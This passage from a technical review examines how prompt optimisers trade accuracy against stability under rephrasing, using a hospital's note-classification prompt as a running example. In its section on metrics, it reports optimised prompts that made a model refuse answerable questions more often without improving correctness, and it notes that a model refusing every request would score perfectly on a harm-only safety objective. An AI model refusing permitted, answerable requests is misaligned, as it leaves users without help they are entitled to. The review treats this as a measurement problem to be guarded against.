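Sampling noisy inputs can never cover every possible one, so a mathematical limit on the damage would be useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, derived one for models that reason in steps. They represent the input and the model's internal state as vectors. If a change to the input has size ‖δ‖, their limit on the change in the state after K steps is:

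‖change after K steps‖ ≤ [ A · γᴷ + C · (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) ] · ‖δ‖

γ measures how much of a disturbance passes from one step to the next, and they assume that it is below 1. C measures how strongly the input affects each step directly. A is the largest possible ratio between the change after the first step and the change to the input.

Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect of noise but can't remove it. Neither claim follows from the formula. The upper limit falls as K grows only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ), but under their definitions A can't exceed C. With A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the upper limit rises from 1.5 after one step towards 2. An upper limit above zero also doesn't prove that any effect remains, because the actual change can be smaller.

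Wang and colleagues' experiments do provide some evidence on the effect of prompt wording. They collected the prompts that TextGrad, OPRO and a third optimiser produced during their searches and ran them on four models. This measures sensitivity to the prompt, although they call the differences input perturbations. On the MATH benchmark, Llama 2 7B averaged 14.2% accuracy and Qwen3-8B averaged 77.2%. Disagreement between the answers from different prompts, where 0 means complete agreement, was 0.475 for Llama 2 and 0.097 for Qwen3. The more accurate model was also more consistent across prompts, as in other comparisons of models.

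Wang and colleagues propose choosing the prompt that tolerates the largest change before the output moves too far, and they report better results than earlier optimisers. In the simplified model they analyse, that tolerance depends on the size of internal vectors, which commercial services usually keep hidden. The hospital could therefore apply this rule only to a model whose weights it holds.

### Does guarding against the worst case harm the ordinary one?

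If a search has already found the prompt with the best average score, switching to a worst-case objective cannot improve that average. Choosing Y instead of X protects the hospital against a surge of emergency notes, but lowers the score by two percentage points whenever the mix stays equal. The worst case may also be very rare, in which case the hospital would accept a lower score every day for protection it seldom needs.

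DRO-InstructZero gives the clearest published examples of such losses. Accuracy on naming antonyms fell from 89% to 78%, and on counting objects from 48% to 38%. Li suggests that the worst-case weights favoured patterns that did not match the exact rule used for scoring. This is plausible, but selection noise could also have caused the drops, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

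TARE and PGO show no comparable loss. TARE never scored below TextGrad, even though it accepts prompts based on how their rephrasings perform. These results don't rule out a trade-off, because the comparisons vary the optimiser and the amount of testing as well as the objective. A cleaner experiment would generate one pool of candidates, choose one prompt by average score and another by worst-case score, and test both on new examples with and without the change.

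Li proposes blending the ordinary and worst-case scores late in the search, but does not report a test of the idea. A simple version would be:

blended score = (1 − λ) · average + λ · worst

X averages 75% over an equal mix and scores 60% on its worst group. Y averages 73% and scores 70% on its worst group. Y wins whenever λ is above one-sixth, so even a modest weight on the worst group can change the choice. If Y instead averaged 65% and scored 62% on its worst group, the hospital would give up ten points on average to gain two on the worst group, and Y would win only if λ exceeded five-sixths.

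## Can a search overfit to the rephrasings it is scored on?

A search that scores prompts on a few rephrasings can overfit to them, just as it can overfit to a few examples. When this happens, the prompt is more stable on the rephrasings used in the search than on new ones. Fu and colleagues warn that a prompt that does well on new examples can still fail on related tasks. Similarly, a prompt might hold up on new rephrasings from the model that wrote the old ones, then fail when a coworker edits it.

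A search can overfit to the rephrasings it is scored on in at least three ways. It may use too few of them, they may all share the patterns of the model that wrote them, or the search may select a prompt that this model barely changes. Arithmetic alone shows the risk of using too few. The evidence about shared patterns is indirect, and the concern about barely changed prompts rests mainly on argument so far.

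### Too few rephrasings

Suppose 10% of reasonable rephrasings would break the hospital's prompt. The chance that none of three random rephrasings would break it is 0.9³, or 73%. TARE and the clinical study both used three. The hospital would need 29 to have a 95% chance of including at least one that breaks the prompt.

| Number of rephrasings | Chance of missing a 10% problem | Share of damaging rephrasings that a clean result can't rule out | Error in average accuracy (points) |
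|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 12% | 14% | 1.1 |
| 29 | 5% | 10% | 0.9 |

The third column applies when none of the sampled rephrasings breaks the prompt. With three sampled rephrasings, even a prompt that 63% of rephrasings would break has a 5% chance of passing all three.

The last column assumes that accuracy varies between rephrasings with a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging r rephrasings leaves an error of 5/√r, however many examples the search uses. More examples give a more precise accuracy for the three wordings tested, but no information about the others. If s is the standard deviation between examples and n is their number, the total error is roughly:

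error ≈ √( 5²/r + s²/n )

For a prompt with 90% accuracy, s, the standard deviation of per-example scores, is 30 points. With three rephrasings, the standard error is 4.2 points on 100 examples and still 2.9 points on 10,000.

Five points is a plausible figure for some models, though newer ones may vary less. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a human-written prompt and then tested it with many other prompts for the same tasks. The standard deviation between prompts averaged 4.8 points over five test sets, down from 8.4 before fine-tuning.

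Choosing between candidates adds to the problem. If 20 candidates are equally good on average and each is scored on three rephrasings of its own, the winner gets an undeserved lead of about 7 points. This comes from the formula for selection noise, with rephrasings in place of examples: 5 · √(2 ln 20 / 3). With 20 rephrasings each, the lead is just under 3 points. As before, the formula tends to overestimate the lead somewhat.

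The table is optimistic if the rephrasings resemble one another, because similar rephrasings tend to fail together. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with reworded factual questions in *Hallucination-R1*. They had a model reword questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. One rewording led to a wrong answer for 9.9% of the questions, and at least one of five did so for 26.0%. If failures were independent, the second figure would have been about 41%. Some questions are evidently fragile under many wordings and others under none, so each extra rewording uncovers fewer new failures than independence would predict.

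### The generator's habits

A language model usually writes the rephrasings, so the search only tests the kinds of changes that model tends to make. Wan and colleagues illustrate TARE with a prompt that contains a role ("You are a helpful counting assistant"), a task, an instruction to think step by step and a rule about the final answer. In one rephrasing, "helpful" becomes "supportive" and "count" becomes "tally". All three of their rephrasings keep the same four parts in the same order. This helps preserve the meaning, but someone editing the prompt might delete the role, put the answer rule first or turn the whole prompt into a list. A search that tries only synonyms could return a prompt that still works when words are replaced with synonyms but fails when someone reorders its parts.

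Wan and colleagues also ran the search with Llama 3.1 8B writing the rephrasings instead of GPT-4o, and accuracy fell by less than five points. But this comparison measures how well the search works with a weaker generator. To detect overfitting, they would have needed to test the prompts found with GPT-4o's rephrasings on rephrasings written by Llama.

Yu and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of generator affects how fragile a model appears. They trained a small generator, based on Qwen2.5-3B, to write varied rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead to wrong answers. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B one rewording of each question it had originally answered correctly. Llama answered 34% of the questions wrong when the rewordings came from the untrained generator and 55% wrong when they came from the trained one.

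Part of that difference comes from how failures were counted. A wrong answer counted only if a judge model agreed that the rewording kept the original meaning, and the judge accepted 65% of the untrained generator's rewordings and 87% of the trained one's. Dividing the failure rates by those shares gives roughly 53% and 63%. The smaller gap that remains still suggests that passing one generator's test doesn't guarantee passing another's.

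### Prompts that the generator barely alters

A prompt can also score well on stability because its rephrasings are nearly identical to it. Suppose the hospital's search compares candidate F with this prompt:

- H: "Answer yes if the note contains 'interstitial lung disease', 'ILD' or 'honeycombing'. Otherwise answer no."

A generator told to preserve the meaning will probably leave the quoted terms in H alone and do little more than replace "contains" with "includes". It has more freedom with F, which is ordinary prose. H could then have a lower flip rate even if a thorough rewrite would damage both prompts equally. A prompt can score well either because it withstands changes or because the generator hardly changes it. Over many rounds, the search might accumulate quotation marks, codes and rigid templates just because the generator tends to leave them alone.

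No study discussed here has shown a prompt search drifting in this direction. The stability may also be partly real, since a colleague rephrasing the prompt might also keep the quoted terms unchanged.

Yu and colleagues report figures that support one step of the argument, although they don't draw this conclusion. They measured how much the rewordings of a question differed from one another, based on shared words and similarity of meaning. Their own generator scored 0.93, Qwen2.5-32B 0.89, DeepSeek-V3 0.88 and Qwen3-8B only 0.48. They describe the Qwen3 models as tending to produce near-copies.

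They then asked Qwen3-8B to answer questions reworded by each of the four generators. In one set, it answered 10.8% of the questions correctly under every rewording when the rewordings were its own near-copies, and about 6% when they came from the other three generators. In a second set, it scored 9.2% with its near-copies and between 3.8% and 7.9% with the others. The same model therefore looked more stable when the generator changed the questions less.

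However, Qwen3-8B both generated the near-copies and answered the questions, and it may simply do better on its own phrasing. The experiment also didn't involve a search, so it shows how near-copies could inflate a stability score but not that an optimiser would exploit them.

### A fixed set or a fresh sample

Each candidate prompt needs its own rephrasings, so a fixed set of rephrasings is usually a fixed list of edits that the generator applies to every candidate, such as "turn the question into a command" or "move the answer rule to the front".

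Scoring candidates on the same rephrasings makes comparisons fairer. If each candidate's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across rephrasings, and two candidates are each scored on three unrelated rephrasings, the standard error of the difference between their average accuracies is 5 · √(2/3), or 4.1 points. If they share the same three rephrasings, and the same edits tend to help or hurt both, much of that error cancels. With a correlation of 0.8 between their results, it falls to 1.8 points.

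The disadvantage is that every candidate is scored on the same short list of rephrasings. Ten rounds of 20 candidates give the search 200 chances to find a prompt that happens to do well on that list. An optimiser model that is shown the failures can also revise the prompt to handle those particular rephrasings.

Using fresh rephrasings in each round makes overfitting harder, because a prompt that scored well by luck would have to do so again on new ones. TARE draws new rephrasings at every step. If a prompt is tested on three new rephrasings in each of ten rounds, the 30 tests have a 96% chance of exposing a problem that affects 10% of rephrasings. But a prompt that first appears in the last round has been tested on only three, so the hospital should test its finalists on extra rephrasings before choosing one.

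A compromise is to apply the same list of edits to every candidate within a round and change the list for the next round. This keeps the comparison between candidates fair, and no list is used long enough for the search to fit it closely. The lists will still share the generator's patterns unless the generator changes too. The data-augmentation test in the PGO study also suggested that greater variety doesn't guarantee a better prompt.

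### How to use fewer calls

Testing 20 candidates with ten rephrasings each on 100 examples takes 20 × 10 × 100 = 20,000 calls to the target model per round. The hospital's accuracy-only search needed 1,670 calls for all ten rounds.

One way to save calls is to run each wording on only a few examples and estimate the rest. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval for this purpose. It works as follows:

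1. Choose pairs of wordings and examples to run, so that every wording gets about the same number of examples and every example about the same number of wordings.
2. Use the results to estimate a quality θᵢ for each wording and a difficulty βⱼ for each example.
3. Predict the chance of a right answer for every pair that was not run.
4. Average the real results and the predictions for each wording, then use these averages to estimate the median, or the accuracy that all but the worst 5% of wordings reach.

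The prediction in step 3 is:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

The formula comes from educational testing, where θ is a student's ability and β is the difficulty of a question. A wording with θ = 2 has a 73% chance of a right answer on a note with β = 1 and a 27% chance on a harder note with β = 3. Suppose the hospital runs this wording on ten of its 100 notes and gets eight right answers. If the predicted chances for the other 90 notes add up to 70, the estimated accuracy is (8 + 70)/100 = 78%. More complex versions also use features of the wording, such as an embedding, so that results from one wording improve the estimates for similar ones.

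Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They had run 15 open models with 100 prompt layouts, so they could compare the estimates with the true results. PromptEval accurately estimated how performance varied across the 100 layouts, using only as much computation as running two of them in full. For most models, the gap between the best and worst layouts averaged about ten points per subject. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about two points, so the five points assumed earlier may be too high for changes of layout alone.

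The hospital's grid would have 200 wordings and 100 notes. This is slightly larger than the grids in another of their tests, which had 136 to 188 wordings and 100 examples per task. About 200 calls were enough to estimate the median accuracy in that test. Estimating the extremes took more calls, which is a disadvantage for a worst-case search. A search also needs a separate estimate for each candidate's ten rephrasings, which is harder than estimating one median for the whole grid.

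PromptEval's formula also assumes that a better wording improves the chance of a correct answer on every example, but Sadrieh found that different wordings suit different examples. PromptEval therefore estimates average accuracy across rephrasings better than it estimates how many patients' answers would change.

Another way to save calls is to eliminate weak candidates early. The hospital could proceed like this:

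| Stage | Candidates | Additional calls per candidate | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | Best 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | Best 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 4 | Best 2 | 300 | 600 |

The two finalists get the full 1,000 calls each, but the round takes 6,600 calls instead of 20,000. The first stage could run all ten rephrasings on ten notes each, which samples the wordings better than running one rephrasing on 100 notes. A good candidate can still score poorly in the first stage by chance, because at 80% accuracy, a score from 100 calls has an error of about four points from the choice of notes alone.

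Maia Polo and colleagues combined early elimination with their formula to find the best prompt in a fixed pool. This combination chose prompts closer to the true best than an existing elimination method did. The researchers left pools that change during the search for future work. An optimiser that generates new prompts in every round would have to estimate each new prompt's quality from very few results.

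### Few tests on unseen rephrasings

A direct test would take a prompt that a search chose for its stability and run it on rephrasings the search did not use. Such tests appear rare, and neither TARE nor the clinical study reports one.

Related tests leave the question open. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) introduces GRACE, an optimiser that alternately refines and shortens a prompt, and tests it by paraphrasing the instructions to the optimiser model, one component at a time. Average accuracy on five tasks stayed between 93.9% and 94.1%. This suggests that the wording of GRACE's own instructions has little effect on the accuracy of the prompts it finds, but the test doesn't show how well those prompts work when they are reworded.

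The program by Xie and colleagues refines prompts by set rules instead of choosing the highest scorer from many candidates, whose score may be due to luck, so their before-and-after comparison doesn't answer the question either.

Experiments that train models on varied wordings provide more evidence, but it bears only indirectly on prompt search because training changes the model's weights.

PAFT fine-tunes a model on many prompts for the same task, switching to another random prompt every few training steps. Ten language models wrote the prompts, and Wei and colleagues set aside about one in nine for testing. The table shows their average results for Llama 3 8B across five sets of reasoning and reading questions.

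| Prompt used in fine-tuning | Average accuracy on unseen prompts | Standard deviation between prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2% | 8.4 |
| One human-written prompt | 81.9% | 4.8 |
| The most accurate training prompt | 80.3% | 3.6 |
| The most robust prompt found by BATprompt | 81.6% | 3.5 |
| Many prompts (PAFT) | 87.5% | 1.2 |

(Wei and colleagues print an average standard deviation of 1.57 for PAFT, but their five figures average 1.2.)

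PAFT's gain extends to prompts outside its training set, so memorising individual prompts can't explain it. However, the split was random, so the same ten models wrote the training and test prompts, and PAFT may have learned how those models tend to phrase prompts.

The BATprompt result is closer to prompt search, since BATprompt uses altered text to look for robust prompts. Fine-tuning a model on the prompt it chose left almost as much variation as fine-tuning on the most accurate prompt. This is discouraging, but the evidence is indirect because the test prompts were not rephrasings of the chosen prompt and fine-tuning had changed the model's weights.

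Hallucination-R1 provides a better test of the generator's habits. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on rewordings from their own generator and tested it on rewordings from all four generators. The model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly under every rewording with the same meaning.

| Generator of the test rewordings | SimpleQuestions: before → after | PopQA: before → after |
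|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' generator | 6.1% → 16.9% | 3.8% → 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 7.9% → 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 9.2% → 12.9% |

The training questions came from SimpleQuestions, but results also improved on PopQA. The gains were slightly larger with DeepSeek-V3's rewordings than with the training generator's, so the model had not merely learned one generator's style. The experiment reworded the questions rather than the prompt, so it tested input perturbations. All four test generators were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the gains extend to human wording. Sadrieh found that gains from consistency training did not carry over to the test distribution, which is a reason not to expect such transfer everywhere.

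In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three paraphrasing models for a method called SAPO. Before training a model on a new task, SAPO generates about 20 paraphrases of the instruction and picks the one with which the model already best predicts the right outputs. Average performance rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-32B as the paraphraser.

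That comparison covers one model and one sequence of tasks, with three runs. SAPO selects for low loss, not stability, and the researchers did not test an instruction chosen from one paraphraser's output on another's output. The results show that the method works with several paraphrasers, but not that it is robust to unseen ones.

In the same study, training with different paraphrases led to almost the same performance on the task itself but very different effects on other tasks. A single score may therefore fail to show that two wordings differ.

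### A test protocol

The hospital can't write the test rephrasings in advance because they depend on which prompt the search selects. But before the search begins, it can set aside notes, types of rephrasing, a second generator and some people to write their own versions, all for testing. Wahle's study is a precedent for separating the types, since it varied prompts by type of paraphrase across 120 tasks and five models.

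1. Reserve 100 test notes. Let the search use synonyms and changes of sentence structure, and reserve changes of order, layout and length.
2. Run the stability search and an accuracy-only search with the same number of calls. Freeze both winners, along with the starting prompt.
3. Write new rephrasings of all three prompts, in the groups shown below.
4. Remove rephrasings that change the meaning or barely change the wording.
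5. Run everything on the test notes. For each group, report average accuracy, worst accuracy and flip rate.

| Group of wordings | What is new to the search | What a drop in this group suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasings used in the search | Only the notes | Overfitting to examples |
| 30 more of the same kinds from the same generator | Individual rephrasings | Too few rephrasings in the search |
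| 30 of the same kinds from another company's model | The generator | Overfitting to the generator's habits |
| 30 of the reserved kinds from the original generator | Kinds of rephrasing | Too narrow a range of edits |
| 12 written by people | The wording and its source | A gap between artificial and real edits |

The four new groups contain 102 wordings. Running them for three prompts on 100 notes takes 30,600 calls, about 1.5 times as many as a full round of the search described earlier. If a problem affects 10% of rephrasings, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that shows it.

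*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) shows one way to do step 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two judges from other companies, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, independently checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the task's constraints, used natural English and changed the wording substantially. This left 262 prompts. The last check guards against near-copies, but the hospital should also compare how much each finalist's rephrasings differ from the original. If one prompt's rephrasings change 10% of its words and another's change 40%, their flip rates aren't comparable.

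Human-written versions are rare in large studies because they take a lot of work. Lunardi and colleagues relied on automatic paraphrasing for almost 54,000 benchmark questions. The hospital has only three prompts to reword, so twelve colleagues could each edit all three in an afternoon. They should edit the prompts as they would for their own use, without knowing which search produced which prompt, and a physician should check that the edits haven't changed the task. If a problem appears in 10% of rewordings, twelve versions have a 72% chance of including at least one that exposes it, so finding no problem would be encouraging but not conclusive.

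The main comparison is between the winning prompts from the stability search and the accuracy-only search. If the stability search's prompt has the lower flip rate on rephrasings from that search's own generator but not on human-written ones, its advantage doesn't extend to the edits the hospital cares about. Comparing it only with the starting prompt could miss this, because the accuracy-only search might have improved stability just as much.

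One of the colleagues' versions may be more accurate than either winner. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a study of small models, rejects picking the best of several phrasings after the test, because the result would measure the prompt search instead of the model. Similarly, the hospital can adopt its colleague's version, but it would need new notes and new rephrasings to find out how good that version is.

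## Does a stable prompt make a model's behaviour reliable?

A hospital can save its chosen prompt and send the same words with every note. If nobody rephrases the prompt, its flip rate under rephrasing seems irrelevant. In the earlier example, candidate F got 90% of the notes right in its exact wording, while candidate D got 80% under every wording. As long as neither the prompt nor the model changes, F is the better choice.

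Stability matters more if the wording changes. F's three rephrasings average 70% accuracy. If an edited version is in use for a share q of the time, F's expected accuracy is (90 − 20q)%, while D's stays at 80%. F is better as long as edited versions are in use less than half the time. The hospital can also rerun its validation notes after every edit, so stability mainly protects against edits that nobody tests.

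Even a typographical edit might change a model's behaviour. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-service system that answers questions from a company's documents. When they put the key instructions in capital letters, the share of "I don't know" answers on an internal test rose from 2.1% to 7.4%. The paper reports 51 test questions, but these percentages fit 94, so the rise was probably from two answers to seven and could be due to chance.

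### When the model changes

A fixed prompt usually stays in use longer than the model it was written for. Casey and colleagues have had to replace models about once a year. When Claude 3 Haiku approached retirement, they tested its prompt on eleven other models. Two could not reliably produce the required output format, and one needed extra examples of it. Six of the remaining nine answered more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets. The new models may simply be stronger, but when the researchers rewrote the prompt for one of them, by hand and with two automatic tools, no version was clearly better than the original.

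Some failures after a model change are unrelated to the prompt's wording. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that 14 of 180 confirmed migrations involved a silent failure, in which the software hid the error. One application identified every dog as a golden retriever, so its flip rate would have been zero.

A prompt's wording matters when the gain from the prompt depends on how one model reacts to it. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts for eight models on chess puzzles. They then ran the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, on the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

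The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. The prompt developed for Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy on all seven by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The researchers chose the prompts by scores on the test puzzles, so selection noise probably inflates the gains on the original models.

Other tests are just as mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged prompts among eleven models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. In *No Loss, No Gain*, prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) used prompts to separate overlapping conversations, and some that had helped Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B.

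Some prompts also transfer well between models. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) found that prompts optimised for GPT-3.5 raised GPT-4o's scores by 1.3 to 3.3 points over default prompts, though further optimisation often erased the gain. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), a study of models that read images, prompts from three other models beat a TextGrad prompt optimised on the target model itself by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The best prompt still came from running the study's own method on the target model.

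One explanation is that a prompt can improve results both by giving information about the task, which should help most models, and by using wording that suits one model in particular. Sadrieh found evidence of the second effect in a fine-tuning experiment. The best wording for one small model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets, compared with at least 16% expected by chance. A new model can also interpret the same words differently. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, quoted in *Prompt Migration* (2025), warns that older prompts may not work immediately because the model follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules.

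If a gain survives rephrasing, less of it probably comes from exact wording, so a stable prompt might transfer better. The chess study can't test this because all six of its optimisers maximised accuracy alone. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two prompts for judging search results. When newer models replaced older ones, one prompt lost far more previously correct answers than the other in nearly every model family. This shows that the choice of prompt matters, but a comparison of two prompts can't show that stability under rephrasing made the difference.

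A prompt whose neighbours also work might do better on new notes even if neither the prompt nor the model changes, because the neighbours' scores are extra evidence that its own score isn't luck. There is little evidence for this benefit. Shen and colleagues found it on GPT-2, and TARE's gains in accuracy may come from its extra testing. If F's exact wording really suits the model, F will keep that advantage on new notes too.

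### Stable answers can be wrong or unresponsive

Agreement between wordings does not indicate whether the shared answer is right, as the prompt that always answers yes showed. In an example from Sadrieh, a model trained to resist rewording answered six difficult questions about cause and effect. It gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

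Sadrieh tries to avoid rewarding such cases by measuring variation only on examples that the model gets right under at least one wording. But this measure can still improve when the model gets worse. If the model answered a question correctly under half the wordings before training and fails under all of them afterwards, the question drops out of the calculation, and average variation usually falls.

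A good prompt must also make the model respond when the meaning changes. Consider two versions of the hospital's rule:

- "Count honeycombing on a scan as a yes."
- "Do not count honeycombing on a scan as a yes."

Suppose four of 100 notes report honeycombing without naming the disease. Changing from one rule to the other should change those four answers and no others. Here are two ways the model might behave, assuming it makes no other mistakes:

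| Behaviour | Accuracy with "Count" | Flip rate when "Count" is rephrased | Answers that change with "Do not count" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| Always treats honeycombing as a yes | 100% | 0% | 0 |

An objective that combines accuracy and flip rate gives both behaviours the maximum score. The hospital would discover the difference only when a physician changed the rule and the answers stayed the same.

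Rewarding stability can also remove a useful rule that the model follows unreliably. Suppose that without the rule the model answers no on all four notes, and that with the rule it answers yes with probability q, independently for each note and wording. Adding the rule then has these effects, in percentage points:

accuracy gain = 4q

increase in flip rate = 4 · 2q(1 − q)

With equal weights on accuracy and flip rate, the rule improves the objective only if q is above one-half. At q = 0.4, the rule raises accuracy by 1.6 points but raises the flip rate by 1.9, so the search would drop it, leaving the model more consistent but less accurate.

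The remedy is to test some changes that should alter the answer. The hospital could run the "Do not count" version on the four affected notes and score the answers against reversed labels, which takes only four extra calls per candidate prompt.

Training methods can have the same gap. CoIN, which Sadrieh tested, makes a model's internal representations of two wordings of the same example more alike and those of different examples less alike. Its training groups never pair one input with two opposite instructions, so that part of the objective does not reward the model for distinguishing an instruction from its negation.

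### What the metrics leave out

Rare failures are easy to miss. If a fault affects one note in 1,000, a test on 100 notes has less than a 10% chance of including an affected one. The hospital would need about 3,000 notes for a 95% chance. Testing ten rephrasings of the prompt on the same 100 notes gives 1,000 answers but still covers only 100 notes.

Changing the model can also cause failures that only some scoring rules record. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models, running each test item 50 times. On an instruction-following test, the latest update lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under looser scoring. The repeated runs matter because, in earlier measurements on open-weight models, a single run missed 42% of the items that reliably changed.

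Reliability is also harder to achieve on long tasks, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If rephrasing changes 2% of an agent's decisions, and the changes are independent, about a third of 20-step runs will contain at least one changed decision. Accuracy on single steps can also be misleading. In the chess study, a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. On puzzles of three or more moves, optimised prompts improved most of the individual moves but led to few additional solved puzzles.

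Lesort and colleagues also had three of the models play up to ten moves against a chess engine. They measured how much worse each move was than the engine's best, in hundredths of a pawn. The optimised prompt had raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's puzzle accuracy by more than seven points, but the model's average loss per move only fell from 56 to 53, well within the variation between runs. Its illegal move attempts rose from five in 278 to ten in 267. The other two models were checkmated less often with their optimised prompts, but their average loss per move didn't improve significantly either.

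Refusals need a separate measure because most automatic scores count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A search that uses such a score won't favour an honest refusal over a confident mistake. Casey and colleagues prefer a refusal to a mistake, as long as the model doesn't refuse too many answerable questions. They used MIPROv2 to adapt their prompt to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, once to maximise word overlap and once to maximise a judge model's score.

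| Prompt | "I don't know": internal test | "I don't know": HotpotQA | Change in correctness: internal test | Change in correctness: HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1% | 4.0% | – | – |
| Optimised for word overlap | 7.5% | 7.5% | +8.0 | −0.5 |
| Optimised for the judge's score | 6.4% | 6.5% | +6.6 | −2.2 |

The last two columns are estimates in percentage points. Casey and colleagues conclude that, with the new prompts, the model avoided some errors on the internal test by refusing more often. It also refused more often on HotpotQA, but correctness did not improve. Neither objective rewarded refusals as such, so the hospital would have to count them separately to notice the change.

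A search can include safety as an explicit objective. *Survival of the Safest*, a method from 2024, evolves prompts for both task performance and security, and gives the user a pool of candidates that balance the two differently. But if the safety score only counts harmful replies, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, much as the constant answer did for stability. The search therefore also needs to include harmless requests that the model should answer.

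Any such objective covers only the failures that somebody thought to test. In *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) argue that a search can reduce known failures but can't discover new ones. They also warn that people often change their criteria after reading a model's outputs. For example, a physician might find a note filed under the wrong patient and realise that neither yes nor no is acceptable. Until someone adds a third answer to the labels, no search will make the prompt handle that case.

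This is practical advice rather than an experimental result, and it is slightly too strong for optimisers that read traces. The coding agent described earlier found that a telephone-support model had never taken a payment, without being told to look for that fault. But people had already chosen and scored the tasks it worked from. Husain and Shankar recommend using automatic optimisation for the final improvements, once people have studied the failures and built good tests.

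### Changing the model instead

If the model itself handled different wordings consistently, the hospital wouldn't need to search for a stable prompt. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tried to achieve this with Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP). They had found that the worst rewording of a request tends to lie relatively far from the original in the model's internal representation, although the correlation with the drop in quality was only 0.36. LAP therefore creates artificial "rewordings" as changes to the model's internal numbers:

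1. Hold the weights fixed and find the largest change δ to the internal state that alters the training loss by no more than a set amount ε. This limit stands in for keeping the meaning the same.
2. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model still produces the right response.
3. Mix in ordinary fine-tuning.

Fu and Barez tested the method on 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each. The figures show how often a judge model preferred the response to one from GPT-4, for Llama 3 8B:

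| Training | Original wording | Average | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.1% | 15.4% | 1.4% | 47.2% |
| Added paraphrases | 11.5% | 13.8% | 1.8% | 39.8% |
| Penalty for inconsistent outputs | 10.8% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 37.8% |
| LAP | 12.6% | 15.5% | 2.0% | 49.8% |

LAP raised the score on the worst wording by about half a point but raised the score on the best wording by more, so the gap between them grew. The consistency penalty did better on the worst wording but lost almost four points on average. LAP also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the original wording, which matters most if the prompt never changes. With Mistral 7B, LAP raised the score on the original wording from 7.9% to 11.1% and on the worst wording from almost zero to 1.6%.

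The small worst-case gain on Llama 3 8B is also uncertain. Another table in the paper lists a worst-case score of 5.0% for LAP on what appears to be the same model and benchmark, and the two reported LAP scores differ by more than the gain.

Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* looks at how different wordings of the same example interfere with each other during training. Each wording produces its own gradient. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

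Prompt-TIES, one of the methods Sadrieh developed, first discards the smallest 20% of each wording's gradients. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the gradients in that direction. If three wordings give +0.6, +0.3 and −0.6, the ordinary average is +0.1. Prompt-TIES picks the positive direction and averages +0.6 and +0.3 to get +0.45.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets with human-written prompts and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. Prompt-TIES and a similar method roughly halved the variation on individual examples in the two smaller models, which had 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and suspects this is why. Size and training method changed together, so the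 experiment can't separate their effects.

Overall, the methods also did little to improve performance on the worst wording. Across all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model. Simply shuffling many wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. Each run with several wordings took six to ten hours, using one H100 processor for the small models and four for the large ones. The whole study used 3,000 processor-hours. Prompt-TIES also needs memory to store a separate gradient for each wording.

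### Asking several times, or repairing the input

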